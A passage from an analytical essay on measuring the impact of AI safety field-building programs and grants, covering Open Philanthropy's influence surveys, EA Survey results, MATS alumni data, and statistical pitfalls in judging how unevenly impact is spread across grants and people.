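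The data, which Rose calls primarily a record of success stories, leave out people who left the field or never entered it. If a workshop drew in 50 people and put off 20 others, only the 50 could have responded. Counting the other 20 would make the distribution more even if the workshop ranked near the top and less even if it ranked near the bottom, so it is unclear which way their absence biases the result.

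The top-factor measure has no point scale, but its counts are too small to make it a good check on the impact points. An influence would need 100 listings, from nearly half of all respondents, to score 100 times as high as one with a single listing. CEA, CFAR and FHI came third, fourth and fifth on the unweighted version with fewer than 16 listings each. An influence that 15 of 217 people listed has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%, so even the order of those three could be due to chance. The sampling error is somewhat smaller if, as Rose believes, the respondents were a substantial fraction of all such people.

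We also have good reason to expect influences to differ less than people do. If one respondent eventually accounts for half of everything the 217 achieve, and divides the credit as Ines did, the fellowship and the grant each get 40% of that half, or 20% of the total, and the other influences share the rest. The distribution of influences can therefore be flat even if the distribution of people is very heavy-tailed.

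The survey is fairly good evidence that no two or three famous efforts produced most of the longtermist workforce of 2020, but poor evidence that small grants differ little from one another. Like the judges' points for Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, the scores are totals, so they don't show value for money.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

OpenAI did very well on the weighted versions of impact points and top influences, but substantially worse on the unweighted ones. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. If ten employees with a weight of 200 each say that OpenAI helped them a lot, their answers count as much as the same answer from 100 people with a weight of 20.

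This method is partly circular. If advisers rate someone highly because she works at an important AI company, and she credits the company with her impact, the company gets a high score for hiring her, even if she would have been just as valuable elsewhere. The employees also answered before a group of them left to found Anthropic, and some might have answered differently a year later.

Showing people the list changed the results just as much. In the weighted results from the open questions, local and university groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, but they came only fourth and seventh once respondents had seen the list. Of 50 respondents examined more closely, about 20% answered inconsistently. They had named one of the listed items as a top factor in their lives, then left it out of their top three influences in favor of something they had not named before.

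One explanation is that people given a list may answer the easier question of whether they like an organization, rather than whether it helped them. But the list may also remind them of something important they had forgotten, so neither set of answers is clearly better. Open Philanthropy gave the four measures about equal weight, which is sensible as long as readers treat a high rank on one measure as weak evidence. The seven influences that did well on several measures are the more reliable result.

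### The funder's own score, and other distant causes

Open Philanthropy was one of the 34 items on the list. It ranked first or second on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on those that did not. Respondents may seldom think of the funder behind a workshop until they see its name. They may also have wanted to please an organization that was paying them $200, could see who had written each answer, and might fund their next project. Open Philanthropy recommended mostly ignoring its rank, partly because it couldn't tell whether people were also crediting it for funding other items on the list.

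Other distant causes have the same problem. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Coefficient Giving in 2026 that he probably owed his job to a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, at a retreat for Harvard and MIT students. Kaufman then joined MATS, where he worked with Redwood. In a survey, he could credit Shlegeris, the Harvard group, the retreat or MATS. He would be much less likely to credit whoever paid for the retreat or first interested its organizers in AI safety.

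Open Philanthropy traced influences back one step in a few cases. When respondents listed career coaching from 80,000 Hours, it gave half the credit to the organization and half to the coach. It also split the credit for some workshops equally between CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ran them together. These were judgment calls, and a different split would have changed the scores. Tracing every influence further back would have required asking the friends and organizers what had influenced them, and then asking the people they named.

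Some influences would never appear in a program's own records. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave Coefficient Giving a list of seven influences on his career in order of importance. His university's effective altruism group came first, and the research phase of MATS came last. His unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, came sixth because applying had introduced him to new ideas. An evaluator who tracks only program alumni would miss this influence, and one who uses rejected applicants as a comparison group would assume that applying had no effect on them.

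### The results that Open Philanthropy held back

Open Philanthropy published scores for only the ten highest-scoring influences on each measure, and withheld the names of some student groups to protect respondents' anonymity. It worried that publishing the lower scores would make those organizations look worse than the evidence justified, since a program might score badly just because of the years in which it was active. It offered to discuss sharing more data with people who needed it for their work.

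This is a fair concern, and similar to Sempere's reason for keeping his assessments of grantees private. But the 40-fold ratio depends on the lowest scores as much as the highest. Readers can't see whether the item at the bottom was a failing organization or a little-known book, or whether one item or ten scored that low. Open Philanthropy did publish graphs showing how the scores were distributed, without names. It could have added each item's type, approximate budget and mix of answers, at least for items too ordinary to identify. That would have let others try different point values and compare influence with cost.

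### What an open survey adds

The research organization Rethink Priorities runs a survey that anyone involved in effective altruism can take. *EA Survey 2020*, which took about 20 minutes to complete, collected 2,166 valid responses, ten times as many as Open Philanthropy's survey the same year. Its respondents came from every cause, including global health and animal welfare, so they are less representative of AI safety than Open Philanthropy's group.

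One question asked which factors had most influenced respondents' personal ability to have a positive impact. Rethink Priorities reports these as the most common answers:

| Influence | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Personal contacts | 38.7% |
| 80,000 Hours website | 37.1% |
| GiveWell | 32.1% |
| Effective altruism groups | 25.6% |
| Books | 21.5% |
| 80,000 Hours podcast | 20.6% |

Personal contacts, 80,000 Hours and local groups were important in both surveys, which makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy's result came only from asking its own network. The main difference is GiveWell, which came third here but is in neither of the two tiers of leading influences from Open Philanthropy's survey. Less engaged respondents chose GiveWell more often, while highly engaged ones more often chose personal contacts, groups and conferences. Open Philanthropy mostly invited highly engaged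 people who worked on other causes, so it would have found little sign of GiveWell's influence even if GiveWell had brought in many donors.

Respondents could also say what had harmed their involvement, and more than half chose none of the listed factors. Personal contacts (13.2%) and 80,000 Hours (9.6%) were the most common harmful influences as well as the most common helpful ones, probably because so many people had come across them. If people who left were also most often harmed by these two, their absence from the survey somewhat exaggerates the lead of the top influences. But Rethink Priorities warns that the answers about harm also come from people who stayed, since those who have been driven away rarely fill in the survey.

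An open survey has its own selection problem, because organizations advertise it to their followers. The effect was modest in 2020, when excluding respondents referred by 80,000 Hours lowered the share who called the organization important for getting involved from around 50% to around 45%.

Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found that 58.0% of respondents considered 80,000 Hours important for getting involved in effective altruism, ahead of personal contacts (44.0%) and groups (36.8%). Changes over time are harder to interpret. GiveWell had become less common as the place where people first heard of the movement, and a reader asked whether it was recruiting fewer people or other sources were recruiting more. Sleegers and Moss replied that the number of respondents from GiveWell had stayed about the same, while the whole sample had grown from just over 2,000 in 2020 to more than 3,500.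 GiveWell's share could fall, then, even if it brought in as many people as before. Another reader suggested that people who came through GiveWell had become less likely to take the survey, in which case a steady count might hide growth in the number it brought in.

Another commenter thought some of the results were circular. The survey's engagement scale gives attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement, so highly engaged people might be expected to find such conferences important. Sleegers and Moss answered that attending a conference is different from finding it important, and that almost a third of those who had attended EA Global by 2020 were not highly engaged. They added that highly engaged people also chose personal contacts much more often, which the scale doesn't mention. Their reply is convincing about the wording of the scale, but it doesn't show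 that conferences make people more engaged, because people who are already committed are more likely to attend them.

### The 2023 survey and the gap since then

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. The 329 respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at AI safety organizations and promising people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy again asked for their top four influences without showing them a list. About 60% named at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy's field-building team was funding.

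| Influence | People who listed it | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

The 60% figure is probably too high for the whole field. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through field-building organizations, and those people were more likely than others to have come through field-building programs. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have influenced their answers.

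University groups got 14 times as many listings as MATS, but this is weak evidence about which is the better investment. Open Philanthropy thinks the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had just begun and many student groups had existed for years. University groups are also a whole category, while MATS is one program. The Atlas Fellowship, which cost an estimated $9 million, got as many listings as MATS, but it was for high school students, most of whom were probably too young to be in the sample. A simple count also gives every listing equal weight, regardless of how much each person goes on to achieve.

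No one appears to have published a similar survey of people who entered AI safety in 2025 or 2026. Respondents to MATS's 2025 alumni survey named skills as the most common benefit, but that survey covers only its own participants. Since 2023, the training programs have grown many times larger, and newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly, whereas most once came to it through effective altruism. A funder that relied on the older surveys would probably give too much credit to effective altruism groups and too little to programs like MATS and BlueDot's courses.

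Paying 300 people $200 each to answer a new survey would cost $60,000, or 0.04% of the $150 million that Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away in 2025. An outside organization could draw a random sample from the staff lists of AI safety organizations, so the funder would not choose the respondents or see their names. The survey could also include people who have left those organizations, and ask everyone how many months or years of their work in the field they attribute to each influence. Respondents would still have to guess, but their answers would not be capped at 10 points, and a funder could compare them with what each program cost.

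## Measuring how widely impact varies

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the best-performing influences got about 40 times as many points as the worst. In the experiment on Open Philanthropy's grants, one of Sempere's judges gave a single grant 71 of 100 points. These results don't show whether influences or grants vary more, because the first is a ratio of best to worst and the second is a share of the total.

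### Three measures that can disagree

An evaluator can divide the value of the best grant by that of the worst, or report how much of the total value comes from the top tenth of grants. Another measure is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the grants' values, or log standard deviation, which shows the factor by which grants typically differ from the middle of the group. With base-10 logarithms, a log standard deviation of 1 means a factor of 10, and 0.5 means a factor of about 3.

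Suppose three funds have each made ten grants.

| Fund | Value of its grants | Best ÷ worst | Top tenth's share | Log standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One worth 100, nine worth 1 | 100 | 92% | 0.60 |
| B | Nine worth 10, one worth 0.01 | 1,000 | 11% | 0.90 |
| C | Five worth 20, five worth 1 | 20 | 19% | 0.65 |

Fund B's grants vary the most by the ratio and the log standard deviation, but the least by the share. Fund A's vary more than Fund C's by the ratio and the share, but less by the log standard deviation. The share is usually the most useful measure for a funder. Fund A would have lost nearly all of its impact if it had missed its best grant, while Fund B's one failure hardly affects its total.

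The ratio is the least reliable of the three, because it grows without limit as the worst grant's value approaches zero. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* shows how misleading it can be. In a set of about 100 health programs in poor countries, the best was around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, but the top 2.5% were only 52 times as cost-effective as the median program and 11 times as cost-effective as the mean. The comparison with the mean is the fairest for a donor who would otherwise choose at random, since random choices get the mean on average.

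In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd recommend reporting the top share, but warn that it depends on the population chosen and breaks down when some values are negative. If one grant does 10 units of good, another does 9 units of harm and eight achieve nothing, the total is 1 and the best grant's share is 1,000%. The log standard deviation also fails here, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Harmful projects may be fairly common. 80,000 Hours examined a database of about 370 US social programs, 19% of which left people worse off. An evaluator could report how many grants did nothing or did harm, then measure the dispersion of the rest.

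### What each kind of evaluation can show

A placement count gives every job equal weight, so if 75% of alumni work in the field, the top tenth of alumni can account for at most about 13% of placements. Stricter thresholds help a little. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 64% of the 106 respondents in the main table had published something since the program, and about 33% had published at a top conference. But because a third of respondents pass even the stricter threshold, it can't identify the one or two who matter most.

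Citation counts have no upper limit, so they can show much larger differences. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted citations to 692 papers on bias in AI, a neighboring field, and found a median of 9 and a mean of 93.5.

| Evaluation | Finding | What it can show about dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded grants | 11 of 23 met or beat expectations | Nothing about the size of a success |
| Judges' estimates | One grant got 71% of one judge's points | Any amount, but errors exaggerate it |
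| Placement counts | 75% of MATS alumni work in the field | Nothing, since all jobs count equally |
| Citations | Mean ten times the median for papers on AI bias | Differences in attention, not value |
| Credit surveys | 40-fold gap, with no influence above 10% | Differences between influences, limited by the point scale |

Only the judges tried to estimate how much more valuable one grant was than another.

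### How errors make impact look more uneven

Suppose the true values of a fund's grants follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If the judges' errors are unrelated to the true values, the variances of the logarithms add up:

variance of estimates = variance of true values + variance of errors

If the true values and the errors each have a log standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates have a log standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

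| | True values | Judges' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log standard deviation (base 10) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile | 44 | 210 |
| Top tenth's share | 45% | 64% |

So errors alone can make the gap between good and bad grants look almost five times as large as it is. An error of 0.5, which means being wrong by a factor of about 3, is realistic. Most of the researchers in Moss's analysis missed their own fitted values by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, on works they knew fairly well.

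Evaluators can correct for this if two judges work independently. The judges' errors are then unrelated, so any correlation between their estimates comes from real differences between the grants. In this example, the correlation between the logarithms of their estimates would be 0.5, so half of the variance is real. Judges who have read the same briefing may make the same mistakes, which would raise the correlation and make the correction too small.

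The highest estimates also tend to be too high, because a grant is more likely to rank at the top if errors have raised its estimate. In the example, if a judge puts a grant at 100 times the typical value, the best guess is that it is worth about 10 times the typical value. Estimates for bednets, which protect people from malaria, fell in a similar way. The health data implied that they saved 90 years of healthy life per $1,000, but GiveWell's 2022 estimates implied about 6. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the drop came from errors in the original estimates, and some from donors having already taken the best opportunities. Bednets were still among the best programs GiveWell knew of.

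### How scales, selection and averaging hide differences

A rating scale with a maximum also makes impact look more even than it is. Daniel and Todd give the example of the film website IMDb, where users rate films from 1 to 10. Most films don't get ratings as low as 0.001, so the best films can't account for much of the total of all ratings, however much better they are.

MATS mentors also rate fellows out of 10, and the average was between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four cohorts that MATS analyzed. Even if everyone in the top tenth had scored 10, they would have received less than 14% of all points. A fellow who founded a new area of research could score at most 39% above the average.

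Selection can also hide differences in impact. Researchers usually run trials of programs that already have a serious backer, so 80,000 Hours interprets its data as showing the spread among plausibly good programs, excluding hopeless ones. If the true log standard deviation is 0.5, for example, the 95th percentile is 44 times the 5th across all grants, but only 9 times among the better half. Open Philanthropy's survey had the same problem because it covered 34 mostly well-known influences. Selection doesn't always reduce dispersion, though. Daniel and Todd found that wealth and citations tend to be more unequal within elite groups, such as billionaires, than in the whole population.

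Averaging judges' scores hides how much they think grants differ in value when they disagree about which grant is best. Suppose three judges each divide 100 points among ten grants, and each gives 80 points to a different grant and splits the other 20 equally among the remaining nine. Each judge believes that a single grant accounts for 80% of the value, but in the average no grant has more than about 28%. Taking the median instead makes all ten grants equal, because each gets about 2.2 points from at least two judges. Sempere, who accidentally used medians for the final results, called them "a pretty terrible aggregation method".

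The averaged points can still be the right guide for a funder who has no idea which judge to believe. But they are poor evidence of how widely impact varies, so an evaluator should also publish each judge's figures.

### Why small samples mislead

The log standard deviations below use natural logarithms, which simplify the formulas. A value of 2 on this scale is 0.87 in base 10. If the value of people's work is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 2, the mean is e^(2² ÷ 2) = 7.4 times the median, and the top 2.3% of people account for half the total value. A random sample of 20 people has a 63% chance of including none of this top group, and the average in samples without them is typically about half the true average.

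Comparing two groups is even harder. The formula for placement rates also works for the value of people's work, once the variance of each group replaces the p(1 − p) terms. For a lognormal distribution, the variance is e^(σ²) − 1 times the square of the mean, where σ is the log standard deviation. With σ = 2, that is 53.6 times. If a program doubles the value of everyone's work, the variance in its group is four times as large:

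people per group = 7.84 × (53.6 + 4 × 53.6) = about 2,100

Detecting a rise in placements from 40% to 60% takes only 94 people per group. But the 631 people who have taken part in MATS are too few to determine from their average impact whether the program doubled the value of their work.

The number of people needed per group depends heavily on the log standard deviation. At 1.15, which is 0.5 in base 10, about 110 would be enough. Evidence on which figure is more realistic comes from other fields. In the larger datasets that 80,000 Hours collected, the top 2.5% of programs were 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean, which implies a log standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.0 if the data are lognormal. The citation counts in *Whose fairness?* imply about 2.2.

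Comparing the average logarithm of impact in each group would reduce the number needed from 2,100 to about 130, but only if the program multiplies everyone's impact by the same factor. If it left 99 people in 100 unchanged and raised the other from average impact to 101 times the average, the mean would still double, but the average logarithm would rise by only 0.05, compared with 0.69 when everyone's impact doubles. An evaluator using logarithms would almost certainly miss the effect.

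### How concentrated impact is among fellows

A member of the MATS team thought it plausible that the top one to five of the 60 fellows in the summer 2023 cohort accounted for most of the cohort's impact, and said that MATS wanted to investigate this further. If the fellows' impact were lognormal, the top five would account for half of it at a log standard deviation of about 1.4, and the top one would at about 2.1. The team member was guessing, but these standard deviations fall within the range from other fields.

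MATS has since published data on jobs, papers and citations, but its analysis of publications after the program gives only each cohort's average citations per fellow. Fellows without a paper have no citations, so the number who have published still gives a minimum for how concentrated citations are. In cohort 9, only 12 of 87 fellows had published, so the nine most-cited fellows must have at least 75% of the citations. That minimum is high mainly because the cohort is recent. In cohort 6, where 57 of 75 had published, the eight most-cited fellows could have as little as 14%.

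The averages imply that the 51 fellows in cohort 5 have about 2,230 citations in total. The paper on language models that prefer their own writing has 449. If one of those fellows wrote it, and the tracker counts citations in a similar way, that fellow has about a fifth of the cohort's total. The top five fellows would then have at least 30%, and possibly far more.

Program-wide totals also limit how evenly citations can be spread across papers. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS reported more than 150 papers, over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 papers had at least 37 citations each and none of the others had more than 37. If the totals were exactly 150 and 7,400, the other 113 papers had at most 4,181 citations, leaving at least 3,219 for the top 37. About a quarter of the papers therefore received at least 43% of the citations. MATS could replace these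 limits with real figures by publishing each fellow's citations without names.

Broader studies of AI safety research provide less information about individual papers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports an average of 33 citations per article, compared with 16 for AI research as a whole. The average would be the same whether every article had 33 citations or one in 100 had 3,300 and the rest had none.

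*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six US universities in the study. For generative AI research as a whole, the five companies in the study wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations.

### Why citations are a weak stand-in for value

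The companies' lead may partly reflect better research, but people also pay more attention to well-known labs. Researchers often cite the paper that everyone else cites, so widely cited papers gain still more citations. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) notes that citations can therefore be heavy-tailed even if scientific ability is not.

Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 AI safety papers at three major machine learning conferences since 2019. Of these, 657 were on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and only nine were on control. Much other safety work appears in reports and blog posts. A report that persuades a government to act may get hardly any academic citations.

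Citation counts are never negative, so a paper that makes AI more dangerous counts in its author's favor. They also change quickly. MATS's average was about 49 citations per paper when it advertised its summer 2026 program, and the totals now on its website give about 86. An evaluator who measures concentration one year after a program may get a very different answer from one who waits five years.

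A direct score for each paper's effect on catastrophic risk would be better but is hard to produce. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* was meant to include a score for relevance to existential risk, but language models judged this relevance poorly and human judgments sometimes contradicted each other.

### What a funder could have known in advance

All these measures describe realized dispersion, which is how much results differ after the fact. A funder choosing grants needs to know the foreseeable dispersion, which is how much the grants' expected values differ given what the funder can find out before paying. The two can be very different. In an example from 80,000 Hours, 1,000 people each buy a lottery ticket and one wins. The winning ticket ends up with all the value, but every ticket had the same expected value beforehand, so nobody could have gained by choosing more carefully.

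Research careers are partly predictable, but luck matters a great deal. Daniel and Todd describe a study of 2,887 physicists with long careers, which modeled the citations to each paper as the physicist's ability multiplied by luck.

| | Top tenth's share | Top hundredth's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck, by paper | 38% | 8.7% |
| Ability, by scientist | 21% | 3.1% |
| Citations over a whole career | 34% | 7.2% |

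By these figures, ability accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in citations to a single paper, measured on a log scale. Over a whole career, luck mostly averages out and differences in ability matter much more. But applicants to a fund that supports newcomers usually have only one or two papers, if any.

Some early signs are still informative. Daniel and Todd cite research in which each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, was associated with 4.5% more citations in mathematics later on. A contestant who scored 20 points more than another would be expected to get about 2.4 times as many.

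In AI safety, MATS's data give mixed evidence on how well fellows' later results can be predicted. In MATS's publication analysis, a model using application data was given pairs of fellows in which only one later published. It picked the right one 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same fellows it had used to build it, so the model would do worse on new ones. A coding test predicted which applicants got in, but MATS found essentially no correlation between test scores and mentors' later ratings. Reviewers' grades for the research plans fellows wrote during the program also predicted little. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 between these grades and whether a fellow later published, in three cohorts.

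None of these tests measures how well anyone can predict large successes, but we can calculate the value of a given level of foresight. Suppose the logarithm of a grant's value has a standard deviation of 2, and a funder can predict some of that variation.

| Variation the funder can predict | Share of total value in the tenth it rates highest | Value of those grants relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
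| None | 10% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 39% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.5 |
| All | 76% | 7.6 |

In every row, the best tenth of these grants would hold 76% of the value in hindsight. But a funder that could predict none of the variation would gain nothing by being selective, while one that could predict even a quarter of it would get almost four times the average value from its top choices. How much of the variation is predictable also depends on who is choosing, since an expert in a research area may be able to predict differences that look like luck to a generalist.

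A funder should therefore use foreseeable dispersion to decide how much to spend on selection and how far to concentrate its money. Realized dispersion matters more for judging the results. If the top 2.3% of grants account for half the value, a fund that makes 20 grants without any foresight has a 63% chance of missing all of the top ones, while one that makes 100 has a 10% chance. If both funds miss them, a donor should be much slower to conclude that the smaller fund has poor judgment.

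A funder could test how well it predicts the value of its grants by recording an estimate of each grant's relative value before paying, then asking independent judges to do the same a few years later. If the funder can predict a quarter of the variation, the logarithms of the two sets of estimates will have a correlation of 0.5. About 30 grants would be enough to detect this, or about 40 if the judges were typically wrong by a factor of 3. The LTFF used to make that many grants in a few months.
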